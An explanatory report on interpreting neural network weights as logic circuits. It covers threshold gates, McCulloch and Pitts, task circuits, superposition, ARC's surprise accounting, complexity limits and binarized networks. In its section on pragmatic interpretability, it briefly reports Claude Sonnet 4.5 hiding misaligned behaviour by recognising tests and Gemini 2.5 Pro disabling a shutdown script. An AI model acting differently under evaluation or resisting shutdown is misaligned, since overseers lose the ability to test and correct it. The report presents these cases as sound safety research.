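# Reading a neural network's weights as a logic circuit

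## What would it mean to read weights as logic?

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function made up of layers of small units, or neurons, which pass numbers to one another. The first layer takes in the data, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph or a numerical code for each word in a sentence. The last layer gives the result, such as a label for the photograph or a prediction of the next word. Most of the computation happens in the layers between. Each connection between two units has a weight, a learned number that multiplies the value passing along it. A unit adds up its weighted inputs, adds its own constant (its bias) and applies a fixed rule to the total. The result is the unit's activation. One common rule, the rectified linear unit or ReLU, turns negative totals into zero and leaves positive totals unchanged.

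A network's weights and biases are its parameters, and a large language model has billions of them. A training program sets their values. It starts with random values, then repeatedly runs the network on examples, measures how far the outputs are from the correct ones, and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error. After training, the parameters stay fixed, while the activations change with each input. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) explains that engineers design the rules of training but not the behaviours that result, and that the product is a web of connections people cannot easily decipher.

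We can still inspect every number in the network. Mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse engineer trained networks, relies on this, and some of its researchers want the weights themselves to be the explanation. The clearest case would be a network whose weights a person could rewrite as statements joined by AND, OR and NOT.

### A single unit as a gate

The link between weights and logic is easiest to see in a threshold unit, a neuron that outputs 1 when the weighted sum of its inputs reaches a set level and 0 otherwise. If a unit has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each either 0 (false) or 1 (true), and both connections have a weight of 1, the weighted sum is x₁ + x₂.

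| x₁ | x₂ | Weighted sum | Output with threshold 2 | Output with threshold 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

With a threshold of 2 the unit is an AND gate, since only two true inputs bring the sum high enough. With a threshold of 1 it is an OR gate. The weights are the same in both cases, so a person could not tell from them alone which gate the unit computes. Modern networks express the threshold as a bias with the opposite sign. The condition x₁ + x₂ ≥ 2 is the same as x₁ + x₂ − 2 ≥ 0, so a bias of −2 gives AND and a bias of −1 gives OR. A NOT gate needs one input, a weight of −1 and a threshold of 0.

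Training seldom produces such round numbers, but the weights can still implement the same logic. The blog post *Logic Through the Lens of Neural Networks* describes a small network trained to report whether the current and previous bits in a sequence were both 1. Its output neuron had a weight of one third on each bit, which gives 0, 0.33, 0.33 and 0.67 for the four rows of the table. Rounding at 0.5 turns these values into 0, 0, 0 and 1, which is AND. Multiplying the weights and the threshold by three gives two weights of 1 and a threshold of 1.5. No sum of two bits falls between 1.5 and 2, so this is equivalent to the AND gate in the table.

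No single threshold unit can compute XOR, the function that outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is true, but three connected units can. An OR unit and an AND unit both receive x₁ and x₂. A final unit, with a threshold of 1, receives the OR result with weight 1 and the AND result with weight −1. If both inputs are true, the final sum is 1 − 1 = 0 and the output is 0. If only one is true, the sum is 1 and the output is 1. Anyone who knew the six weights, the three thresholds and the rule of the units could write down the formula (x₁ OR x₂) AND NOT (x₁ AND x₂) without running the network. That formula is a reading of the network's weights. In this report, a reading is an account, in logic, code or words, of what some weights compute.

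### Two meanings of "circuit"

The three-unit network is a logic circuit, a network of gates that turns true-or-false inputs into true-or-false outputs. Interpretability researchers usually use "circuit" more loosely. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) defines a circuit as a subgraph of a neural network, made up of linked features and the weighted connections between them. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) defines circuits more finely, with each edge a single nonzero weight, and looks for the smallest such circuit that still performs a chosen task. Both are better called "task circuits", because they may average, scale or compare quantities and need not contain any logic gates. Reporting a circuit for some behaviour therefore doesn't show that the network implements logic.

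The features in that definition are properties of the input that the network represents internally. In InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs, Olah and colleagues found neurons that respond to curves at a particular angle, and a neuron that detects cars by combining wheels at the bottom of its field of view with windows at the top. The weight between two neurons would be fairly simple to interpret if each neuron represented one feature, but many neurons respond to several. One in the same network responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, and the researchers found no subtle property that the three share.

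The leading explanation for such neurons is superposition, in which a network stores features in overlapping sets of neurons, so that one neuron takes part in several features. Olah and colleagues saw what looked like superposition in the layer after the one with the car neuron. That layer had no clean car detector and spread the car feature over several neurons that mainly detected dogs. They suggest that this saves neurons and does little harm as long as cars and dogs rarely appear in the same place, because later layers can still recover each feature. Gao and colleagues still describe superposition as a hypothesized cause of unreadable neurons. Superposition is the main practical obstacle to reading weights, because it breaks the match between a unit and a proposition that the XOR example depended on.

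Researchers use ablation to find out which parts of a network a behaviour depends on. They remove or overwrite a part and see whether the behaviour changes. Gao and colleagues freeze a deleted node at its average activation over the training data, so that the rest of the network still receives a plausible value. Ablation shows that the task circuit is sufficient for the behaviour if the behaviour survives the removal of everything else, and that the circuit is necessary if removing it alone destroys the behaviour.

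### From nerve nets to language models

The idea of describing neurons in logic goes back to *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity* (McCulloch and Pitts, 1943), which modeled the brain. Because a nerve cell either fires or does not, McCulloch and Pitts treated its firing at a given moment as a proposition that is true or false. In their model, a neuron fires when enough of its excitatory inputs fire together, unless an inhibitory input is active. They also showed that nets are equivalent if inhibition only raises the threshold, much like a negative weight does in a threshold unit.

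From these assumptions they proved a correspondence in both directions. For any net without loops, one can write a logical expression for when each neuron fires, starting with the neurons nearest the input and substituting each expression into the next. Conversely, one can build a net for any expression of the right kind from a few standard pieces for delay, OR, AND, and "A and not B". This excludes expressions that are true when all their elementary propositions are false, because neurons in this model do not fire without excitation. A NOT gate on its own is therefore impossible in their system, although it is easy to make with the modern threshold unit above.

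One of their examples is an illusion of the skin. A cold object that touches the skin only for a moment produces a feeling of heat, while one that stays longer produces only a feeling of cold. With time in steps of one synaptic delay, McCulloch and Pitts wrote the conditions as:

- Heat is felt at time t if the heat receptor fired at t − 1, or if the cold receptor fired at t − 3 and not at t − 2.
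- Cold is felt at time t if the cold receptor fired at both t − 2 and t − 1.

They then built a net for these sentences, working from the innermost bracket outwards. Every connection in it has a stated purpose because they wrote the logic before wiring the net.

Real neurons tire and learn. McCulloch and Pitts dealt with this by substituting fictitious nets that have fixed connections but behave in the same way, and they cautioned that "neither of us conceives the formal equivalence to be a factual explanation." They also pointed out that indefinitely many different nets realize any given expression, so observing behaviour does not identify the net behind it. Both warnings apply equally to a trained artificial network, although anyone can examine its wiring.

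Seventy-seven years later, Olah and colleagues studied networks wired by training rather than by a logician. In their essay, they argued that once a researcher knows which features two neurons represent, the weights between them become meaningful, and that researchers can read algorithms directly from the weights. Their best example is the curve detector. In InceptionV1, a later curve detector receives input from an earlier, cruder one through a five-by-five grid of weights, one for each relative position. The positive weights lie along a curve, with small negative or zero weights around them, so the later unit becomes active when the earlier ones have found a matching piece of curve at each point along the line. Detectors for the opposite orientation inhibit it. The researchers also set weights by hand on this plan and obtained units that largely mimicked the originals. They acknowledged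 that they did not understand the role of many smaller weights, and they presented their general claims as speculative. The essay also mentions circuits that implement AND, OR or XOR over high-level visual features, but most of its examples are patterns of excitation and inhibition that nobody would naturally write as a Boolean formula.

*Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (Adler, Alistarh and Shavit, 2025) is the closest modern work to the 1943 programme. Its goal is to extract Boolean expressions from trained networks by analysing which weights are positive, negative or zero, without looking at activations. The networks it studies are small, and most have one hidden layer and were trained to compute a Boolean formula.

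Companies that study language models have broader aims and do not promise Boolean logic. OpenAI, which trains models with most weights forced to zero, says the goal of mechanistic interpretability is to reverse engineer a model's computations completely. It hopes this will improve oversight of AI systems, give early warning of unsafe or strategically misaligned behaviour, and make future systems easier to debug. It concedes that such work has so far been less immediately useful than monitoring the reasoning that some models write out before answering. *An ambitious vision for interpretability*, a personal essay by a member of OpenAI's interpretability team, compares studying a model only from outside to debugging a program with print statements, each of which gives a few bits of possibly misleading information. Understanding the mechanism is like using a proper debugger. The essay also argues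 that a safety method whose workings people understand is more likely to hold up on future models, or at least to give some warning before it fails.

One reader commented on the essay that full understanding is unattainable because AI systems absorb more detail about the world than any person can hold. The reader also argued that answering even a narrow question requires an argument that no hidden structure elsewhere in the network overturns the answer. The first objection applies to understanding a whole frontier model, but much less to reading one small part of it. The second is harder to answer because it applies to small parts as well.

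Goodfire, an interpretability company, puts more emphasis on engineering. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) object to methods that fit simpler functions to a network's activations and then explain those functions. They argue that such explanations are hard to relate to the parameters that do the computing, which makes it difficult to edit a model precisely or to predict how it will perform on data unlike what researchers studied. They instead split the weight matrices into simple parts. Goodfire's *Paper Summary* describes a precise edit made this way, in which the researchers found a part that recognizes the eyes of emoticons such as ":(" and rewrote it, without further training, so that the model predicts a shocked face every time. In the long term, the company hopes to design networks intentionally, with more of the properties people want.

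### What a successful reading needs

A successful reading needs a meaning for the inputs, a rule for each unit, and evidence that the network works as described, whether the target is a Boolean formula or something looser.

Unless we know what its inputs mean, we can tell only that the AND gate in the table needs two numbers to both be 1. The same weights could detect a car from wheels and windows, or an illness from two symptoms. *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (Olah, 2022) compares parameters to a compiled computer program and activations to its variables. A parameter makes sense only to someone who understands the activations on both sides of it, just as y = x + 5 makes sense only to someone who knows what x and y are. The inputs to the first layer are usually easy to understand, since people know what a pixel or a word is. Deeper in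 the network, the inputs are activations that somebody has to interpret, and superposition multiplies the work. Olah and colleagues note that a connection between two neurons with five meanings each amounts to 25 connections that nobody can consider separately.

The same parameters can compute different things depending on the unit's rule. Weights of 1 and 1 with a bias of −1 make an OR gate in a threshold unit, as shown above. In a ReLU unit they make an AND gate, because the total x₁ + x₂ − 1 is 1 when both inputs are 1 and zero or negative otherwise, so the unit outputs 1 in the first case and 0 in the other three. Adler and colleagues use this form of AND. A ReLU unit can also receive and produce values between 0 and 1, in which case anyone reading it as logic has to state which values count as true.

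A reading needs evidence because it can match the network's outputs and still describe the wrong mechanism. Agreement, the share of inputs on which the reading and the network give the same output, cannot rule this out by itself because, as McCulloch and Pitts pointed out, many different nets produce the same behaviour. A reader of weights wants faithfulness, the degree to which the reading describes the steps by which the network reaches its output. Ablation provides some evidence of it. So does predicting the effect of editing a weight and then making the edit, which Olah and colleagues proposed as a way to falsify a claimed circuit. A reading can also predict failures that nobody has yet observed. Gao and colleagues concluded from one task circuit that their model judged how deeply a list was nested by averaging a signal over all the preceding text. They predicted that the model would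 therefore close nested lists wrongly once the lists were long enough, and they confirmed this by testing the full model on longer lists.

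## Why is a complete list of weights not already an explanation?

Anyone who has all of a network's weights and biases, and knows the rules its units follow, can calculate its output on any input, given enough time. *Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) points out that neuroscientists would very much like to have such access. A map of the connections between nerve cells shows only which weights are not zero, while people who study artificial networks already have the sign and size of every weight.

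Someone can have every weight in a network and still not understand how it works. In January 2026, the nonprofit Alignment Research Center (ARC) released *AlgZoo*, a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters that perform simple tasks, such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. One of them has 432 parameters, few enough to print on a page, and is correct on 95.3% of random ten-number sequences. ARC's researchers put substantial effort into understanding this network but did not fully succeed. The largest one they thought they more or less understood had 32 parameters.

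An explanation has to offer something the list of weights lacks. Perhaps it must be short enough for a person to follow, have parts with meanings, or let a person answer questions about the network's behaviour without running it. A description can meet one of these requirements without meeting the others.

### What counts as transparent

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, argued that "interpretability" covers several different ideas. Some explanations, such as a verbal justification or a set of similar cases, can be useful without describing how a model works. Lipton called these post-hoc explanations and reserved "transparency" for an understanding of the mechanism, which can take three forms:

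- Simulatability applies to the whole model. A person can take the input and the parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation that leads to the output.
- Decomposability applies to the parts. Each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation, as when a step in a medical model picks out patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150.
- Algorithmic transparency applies to the training method. For a linear model, for example, we can prove that training will arrive at a single solution.

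A complete list of weights can be too long for a person to work through. At one multiplication a second, a person would need more than 30 years to go through a billion weights once. The list also doesn't explain what the network's parts mean or why training produced those values.

Some later authors use the third term differently. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) defines a model as algorithmically transparent if the mathematical process from input to output is fully open to scrutiny. By that definition, any network with published weights is transparent, even if nobody understands it. The definition describes access to a mechanism, which is necessary for reading weights but much weaker than an explanation.

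*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) treats the three forms as nested, so that every simulatable model is also decomposable. This doesn't follow from Lipton's definitions. Lipton counts a model as decomposable only if its inputs are interpretable, but a person can work through the three-unit XOR network in seconds without knowing what x₁ and x₂ stand for. Even when the inputs are named, the meaning of a weight can depend on what else is in the model. Lipton notes that in a linear model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination might be positive or negative depending on whether the model also has inputs for old age, infancy or immune deficiency.

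*Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) measured simulatability by asking people to pick a formula's output from several options. It measured decomposability by asking them how the formula behaved when one variable moved within an interval. The second task is closer to what most people want from an explanation, because a correct answer covers many inputs.

### Why length is a poor test

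Lipton admitted that "reasonable time" is subjective, but argued that human limits restrict the disagreement to a few orders of magnitude. By this standard, a long list of rules or a deep decision tree can be less transparent than a compact neural network. A decision tree is a branching series of yes-or-no tests in which each path ends at a label. The tree may be enormous even if each path is short, so Lipton suggested that there might be two kinds of simulatability, one based on the size of the model and one based on the work needed to compute a single output.

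There can also be less to understand than the number of weights suggests. *Compressed Computation* (2025) reports on small ReLU networks trained to compute the AND of every pair of their inputs. The trained layer was densely connected, but its weights took only two different values, so each entry in the list carried far less information than an arbitrary number would.

A network's weights are already short compared with a list of everything the network does. A table of outputs for a Boolean function with 100 inputs would need 2¹⁰⁰ rows, or about 10³⁰. Olah argues that programmers can understand software despite its vast number of possible inputs because the code describes its behaviour without listing it. He considers a network's parameters a finite description of the same kind. He warns against expecting the explanation to be short, since it may take at least as much work as reverse engineering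 a large, complicated program.

### Predicting behaviour without running the network

ARC defines an explanation by what it lets someone predict. On this view, an explanation of a network is an estimate of its performance, deduced from its structure instead of from a sample of its answers. A practical test is whether this estimate is at least as accurate as one from random sampling with the same amount of computation.

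ARC has a stricter test for full understanding, called surprise accounting. It adds the surprise in the results that the explanation relies on to any surprise that remains about the network's accuracy, both measured in bits. Confirming that a weight is positive, when it could equally have been negative, adds one bit. ARC considers a network fully understood when the total is no larger than the number of bits of optimization used to select its weights.

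The researchers met this standard for a network with ten weights that finds the smaller of two numbers and is wrong about once in 13,000 tries. Its neurons are ReLUs without biases, so the possible pairs of numbers fall into a few regions, and within each region the decision depends on a weighted difference between the two numbers. In four regions, the decision is correct as long as one coefficient is larger than the other. In two more, the coefficients have to be almost equal, and they match to about 1 part in 2,048. Checking the signs and sizes of the weights took 14 bits, comparing the coefficients in the four regions took 4, and checking the near-equalities took about 22. ARC judged the total of 40 bits to be plausibly as much information as training had put into the network. The same argument gives the error rate almost exactly, while sampling would need tens of thousands of trials to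 do so.

This method becomes useless in deeper networks because the number of regions grows exponentially with depth. If we checked them one by one, the explanation would soon contain more bits than the weights themselves.

For the 432-parameter network, ARC looked for meaningful activations instead. It found that one neuron approximately tracks the largest number seen up to two steps earlier, and that others compute similar maximums with one number left out. That accounted for five of the sixteen hidden neurons. Most of the other eleven had denser connections. The researchers used the same idea to design a larger network by hand. It was 99% accurate, but they couldn't match most of the trained neurons to neurons in it, so they hadn't established that the trained network does the task the same way.

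### Weights as a compiled program

Olah's comparison of parameters to a compiled program had already appeared in the article by Voss and colleagues. A compiled program is also complete, and it runs even if nobody can read it. Someone who reverse engineers it has to name its variables. Voss and colleagues name the neurons in vision networks using feature visualization, which automatically produces an image of what a neuron responds to. Without such names, a plot of the weights shows that the network has learned neat spatial patterns but reveals little about their purpose.

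A complete list of weights can be unreadable in the same way as a compiled program. The comparison gives some grounds for optimism, since people do eventually understand programs as large as operating systems. But a compiler starts with source code that somebody wrote, whereas training produces the weights directly, so there may be no readable version to recover.

Programs also tend to store one thing in each memory location. Olah attributes this partly to programmers finding such layouts easier to think about and partly to hardware handling them efficiently. A neural network's activation function similarly favors giving each feature its own neuron, but many neurons still respond to several unrelated features.

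Small weights have no obvious counterpart in a program. Voss and colleagues usually examine the largest weights and skip the small ones, because there are too many to inspect. They do not know how much of the network's behaviour depends on the small weights, but suspect these could be important.

Combining weights across layers can also mislead. To see how one neuron affects another two layers later, Voss and colleagues multiply the weights along each path between them and add the products, ignoring the activation rule. Suppose an input z reaches two ReLU units, one with weight 1 and the other with weight −1, and both feed an output with weight 1. The combined weight is 1 × 1 + (−1) × 1 = 0, which suggests that z has no effect. But the first unit outputs z when z is positive, and the second outputs −z when z is negative, so the final output is the absolute value of z. Voss and colleagues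 found this kind of cancellation in InceptionV1's boundary detectors, which respond to changes between fine and coarse texture in either direction. Earlier neurons can strongly excite or inhibit these detectors, depending on the context, yet the combined weights make those neurons look almost irrelevant.

### When the logic is exact

None of these difficulties would arise in a network of threshold units with named inputs, since its weights translate directly into AND, OR and NOT. Audemard, Bellart and colleagues (2021), in *On the Computational Intelligibility of Boolean Classifiers*, studied how much such a translation would help. A Boolean classifier takes true-or-false features and gives a yes-or-no label. They asked whether an algorithm can answer nine kinds of question about it in a time that grows only polynomially with the classifier's size. (Where a question has many answers, the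 limit applies to the wait between one answer and the next.)

The running example identifies common hollyhocks from four features. A plant qualifies if it has deciduous foliage and either heart-shaped leaves or both large flowers and a light green stem. The first three questions in the table are about a plant with all four features.

| Question | Answer for the hollyhock classifier |
|---|---|
| What is the smallest set of features the plant could keep, losing the rest, without changing its label? | Deciduous foliage and heart-shaped leaves |
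| Which known features settle the label, whatever the others are? | The same two |
| What is the most similar plant with the other label? | One that differs only in lacking deciduous foliage |
| How many combinations of features get a given label? | 11 of the 16 are not hollyhocks |
| Which combinations are they? | A list of those 11 |
| Does a label require or exclude some feature? | Every hollyhock has deciduous foliage |
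| Is any feature irrelevant to the label? | No |
| Can gaining a feature stop a plant from being a hollyhock? | No |
| How far can a hollyhock be from a chosen typical example? | Two features, if the example has all four |

Fast algorithms can answer all nine questions for decision trees of any size, but the questions are NP-hard for Boolean multilayer perceptrons (layered networks of threshold units) and binarized neural networks (whose weights are all 1 or −1). A fast general method for an NP-hard problem would prove that P = NP, which most experts doubt. The questions are also NP-hard for random forests, boosted trees, decision lists and formulas that join several ANDs with OR.

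A person could understand every unit and connection in a network without knowing whether it can ever output 1. For example, a puzzle might have hundreds of conditions, each of them an OR such as "x₁ or x₇ or not x₂₀". A network can check each condition with one threshold unit and use a final AND unit to output 1 only if all of them hold. Anyone can write down this network's formula from its weights, but finding an input that makes it output 1 means solving the puzzle, and nobody knows a method that does this quickly for every such puzzle.

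These results describe the worst case, and particular networks may be much easier. A decision tree makes the questions easy to answer, but it can be very large. A tree that reports whether an odd number of 30 inputs are true has to test every input on every path, so it needs 2³⁰ endpoints, more than a billion. A network of 31 threshold units can do the same job. Thirty of them detect "at least one true input", "at least two" and so on, and the last adds their outputs with alternating signs. The sentence "an odd number of inputs are true" is a better explanation than either the tree or the list of weights, and it answers all nine questions immediately.

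Larger circuits may have no such sentence. *threshold computers*, a project on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, builds whole processors out of threshold gates. Each gate is easy to understand, but knowing all of them would not reveal what program the processor was running. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) likewise points out that a person cannot work out a model's decision by thought alone if the model contains a very large number of rules.

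The circuit a language model uses for a single task can also be too large to follow. In 2022, researchers described how a small language model picks the right name to complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Leo Gao notes in *An ambitious vision for interpretability* that their circuit has over two dozen attention heads, the components that move information between words. Each head has 64 channels, so the circuit has more than 1,500, and it leaves out the model's other main type of layer.

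### Should researchers aim for a complete reading?

According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), the complete reading that OpenAI and others aim for might be as explicit as pseudocode. At the end of 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that the company's interpretability team had stopped pursuing that aim. According to the interviewer Wiblin, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind thinks the most ambitious vision is probably dead. The announcement is more cautious, since it allows that more time and investment might improve the prospects and doesn't ask others to stop.

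The team thinks a near-complete reading is far out of reach for several reasons. Superposition can extend across layers. Models now do much of their work over long conversations and through external tools, which makes the process more complicated. Methods that split activations into features leave errors that show no sign of going away. When researchers ablate one part of a network, other parts may compensate, which makes the result hard to interpret. And nobody has found a way to make networks designed for readability efficient enough at the scale of the leading models.

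The team also argues that partial understanding can be enough. When Anthropic tested its model Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to 0%, because the model had become much better at recognizing tests. Anthropic's researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a pattern of activations linked to this recognition, then subtracted the pattern while the model ran. Misaligned behaviour then appeared about 8% of the time. The researchers had exposed a flaw in a safety test even though they understood very little of the model's mechanism.

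Gao's essay defends the complete reading. Its main evidence is that newer task circuits, from models trained with most weights at zero, need only about half a dozen channels and neurons for behaviours roughly as complex as the one with Mary and John. People can often understand such a circuit in a day. Gao concedes that the comparison is imperfect, because these were new models designed to be readable. The next target would be a fully interpretable equivalent of GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 language model. Recurring patterns in this interpretable model might help with understanding larger ones.

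Gao also argues that the field can measure its progress, for instance by replacing a model's activations with ones predicted from an explanation and checking whether performance drops. Every technique currently scores zero on the strictest measures. Gao takes this to mean there is plenty of room for improvement, but it also supports DeepMind's view that a complete reading is a long way off.

A sceptic commenting on the essay suggested that ambitious researchers might settle for answers that are only more robust than those from other methods, and asked how they would then differ from the pragmatists. Another commenter replied that when developers use an internal warning sign to correct a model, training also rewards changes that hide the sign, whereas someone who understood the mechanism could correct the problem at its source.

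*The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects that judging research by its results on practical tasks will favour whatever performs best over whatever explains most. DeepMind answers that a task can itself test understanding. In one case from *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the model Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. The researchers read its written reasoning and concluded that conflicting instructions had confused it. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, the model always complied. This is good evidence about the cause of that behaviour in that setting, but it doesn't rule out other causes elsewhere. People hope to rule those out by reading the weights.

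ARC calls its approach "ambitious" and "mechanistic", but perhaps not "interpretability", because people don't need to understand the explanations it seeks. *competing with sampling*, a summary of ARC's research aims, describes explanations that may be as large and as incomprehensible as the model itself. An algorithm would use them to estimate the model's outputs. In *predicting a network without running*, the blogger jamesrahenry describes a related ARC contest with more than $150,000 in prizes. Entrants use a network's weights to estimate the average output of each of 256 neurons, with too little computing power to find the answer by brute-force sampling.

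## When does a neuron compute a logic gate exactly?

A threshold unit with true-or-false inputs always computes some Boolean function exactly, because it gives a definite 0 or 1 for every combination of inputs. That function may be a familiar gate or one that takes a long formula to write down. A function of n such inputs is a threshold function if there are weights w₁ to wₙ and a threshold T for which the output is 1 when

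w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ ≥ T

and 0 otherwise. The corresponding bias is −T.

### Gates as counting rules

When every weight is 1, the sum is the number of true inputs. A threshold of n therefore gives AND and a threshold of 1 gives OR, as in the two-input case. Thresholds in between give "at least M of N" rules, such as a majority vote.

Negated inputs fit the same scheme. Since NOT x equals 1 − x, we can replace −x with (NOT x) − 1. An input with a weight of −1 therefore counts when it is false, as long as we lower the threshold by 1. In the last row of the table, q is the number of negated inputs.

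| Rule | Weights | Threshold | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND of n inputs | All 1 | n | −n |
| OR of n inputs | All 1 | 1 | −1 |
| NOT x | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| At least M of N inputs | All 1 | M | −M |
| At least M of N conditions, q of them negated | 1 for plain inputs, −1 for negated ones | M − q | q − M |

The last row covers all the others. It also covers "0 of N", which is always true, and "N + 1 of N", which is always false. *Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks* (2020) includes both of these trivial cases among its rules.

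Every neuron in a binarized network is an M-of-N rule, because its weights are all 1 or −1. Yang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks*, built software that works with these rules directly. The usual alternative translates each neuron into many small OR conditions, which can number in the millions for a few hundred neurons. They tested both approaches on 960 problems that ask roughly how many small changes to an input would change the network's answer. Their software produced an estimate with a machine-checked certificate for 827 problems, compared with 41 for the translated version. For a program, at least, an M-of-N rule describes such a neuron much better than a formula in AND and OR does.

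A unit with unequal weights can compute rules that can't be expressed by counting active inputs. For example, one unit can compute the hollyhock classifier with weights of 3 for deciduous foliage, 2 for heart-shaped leaves, 1 for large flowers and 1 for a light green stem, and a threshold of 5. Foliage and leaves together reach 5, as do foliage, flowers and stem, but without foliage the other three features add up to 4, which is below the threshold.

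### Why XOR needs a second layer

There are 16 Boolean functions of two inputs, and a single threshold unit can compute 14 of them. The exceptions are XOR and its opposite, XNOR, which outputs 1 when the two inputs are equal. A single unit for XOR would have to satisfy four conditions:

- 0 < T, so that it stays off when both inputs are false.
- w₁ ≥ T, so that it fires when only x₁ is true.
- w₂ ≥ T, so that it fires when only x₂ is true.
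- w₁ + w₂ < T, so that it stays off when both are true.

Adding the second and third conditions gives w₁ + w₂ ≥ 2T. Because T is positive, 2T is greater than T, which contradicts the fourth condition. A neuron can't compute XNOR either, because reversing the signs of its weights and adjusting its threshold would make it compute XOR.

We can picture the four combinations of inputs as the corners of a square. A threshold unit outputs 1 on one side of a straight line and 0 on the other. It cannot compute XOR, because XOR is true at two opposite corners and no line separates those from the other two.

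The OR and AND units in the three-unit XOR network solve this problem by changing what the final unit receives.

| x₁ | x₂ | OR unit (threshold 1) | AND unit (threshold 2) | OR − AND | Output (threshold 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The first layer gives the same pair of values, 1 and 0, for both inputs on which XOR is true. The final unit therefore receives only three distinct points, which a line can separate correctly. Changing the final unit's weights to −1 and 1 and its threshold to 0 gives XNOR.

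With more inputs, the share of functions that fit in one unit falls quickly, to 104 of 256 for three inputs and 1,882 of 65,536 for four. *A New Look at BDDs for Pseudo-Boolean Constraints* (Abío, Nieuwenhuis and colleagues, 2014) gives a simple-looking example that doesn't fit, "not both x₁ and x₂, and not both x₃ and x₄". A unit for this rule would have to output 0 when only x₁ and x₂ are on and when only x₃ and x₄ are on, so the sums for those two cases would total less than 2T. It would also have to output 1 when only x₁ and x₃ are on and when only x₂ and x₄ are on, so those sums would total at least 2T. Both totals are w₁ + w₂ + w₃ + w₄, so no weights will work.

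These limits apply to units that switch on at a single threshold. *Logic Through the Lens of Neural Networks* describes neurons with a wave-shaped activation, each of which can compute XOR on its own. For instance, cos(πx₁ + πx₂ + π) is 1 when exactly one input is true and −1 otherwise.

### A neuron that takes a vote

*On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks* (Shi, Shih and colleagues, 2020) describes a neuron that fires when 1.15A + 0.95B − 1.05C ≥ 0.52. The paper draws it with the simpler rule A + B − C ≥ 1, which gives the same output for all eight inputs.

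| A | B | C | A + B − C | 1.15A + 0.95B − 1.05C | Number true among A, B and NOT C | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1.05 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.95 | 2 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −0.10 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.15 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.10 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2.10 | 3 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.05 | 2 | 1 |

The neuron outputs 1 exactly when at least two of A, B and NOT C are true. Adding 1 to both sides of A + B − C ≥ 1 confirms this, because it gives A + B + (1 − C) ≥ 2, where 1 − C is the value of NOT C. Shi and colleagues write the function as [NOT C AND (A OR B)] OR [C AND A AND B], which is correct but makes it harder to see that all three conditions count equally.

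In the fifth column, the largest sum that leaves the neuron off is 0.10 and the smallest that turns it on is 0.95. Any threshold above 0.10 and up to 0.95 would give the same logical function as the neuron's threshold of 0.52.

The relative sizes of weights can also mislead. Abío and colleagues compare the conditions 3x₁ + 2x₂ + 4x₃ ≤ 5 and 30,001x₁ + 19,999x₂ + 39,998x₃ ≤ 50,007. Both mean that x₃ cannot be true together with x₁ or x₂. x₁ and x₂ play identical roles, even though x₁'s weight is about 50% larger.

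### From a neuron to a circuit

A truth table doubles in length with each extra input, so Shi and colleagues instead compile each neuron into an ordered binary decision diagram. The diagram is a flowchart that tests inputs one at a time in a fixed order and merges branches that lead to the same remaining decision.

The method relies on a simple property of threshold units. Once we know some of the inputs, what remains is a smaller unit with the same weights on the remaining inputs and a new threshold. For the voting neuron, testing A, then B, then C, the steps are:

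1. If A is true, the remaining condition is B − C ≥ 0. If A is false, it is B − C ≥ 1.
2. If A and B are both true, the condition becomes −C ≥ −1, which always holds, so the output is 1.
3. If both are false, it becomes −C ≥ 1, which never holds, so the output is 0.
4. If only one of them is true, it becomes −C ≥ 0 in either case, so the two branches merge and the output is NOT C.

The finished diagram contains only four tests. It also gives a third way to describe the neuron: if A and B agree, the neuron outputs their shared value, and otherwise it outputs NOT C.

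A program can turn a diagram into a logic circuit by replacing each test of an input x with the formula (x AND the result if true) OR (NOT x AND the result if false). It then connects the neurons' circuits in the same way as the neurons. The combined circuit computes exactly the same function as the network of threshold units.

This circuit may still be too hard to query, so Shi and colleagues convert it into a sentential decision diagram, a more restricted circuit that makes some questions easy to answer, such as how many inputs satisfy it. The parts that feed an AND gate share no inputs, so a program can count the ways to satisfy each part and multiply the counts. At most one part feeding an OR gate can be true at a time, so the program can add the counts.

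### What the compiled networks revealed

Shi and colleagues tried this on small networks that distinguish two handwritten digits in 16-by-16 black-and-white images. They trained the networks with sigmoid activations, which rise smoothly from 0 to 1, and then replaced the sigmoids with step functions. Each neuron in the first layer takes input from only nine pixels, so exact compilation was practical even though each image has 256 pixels.

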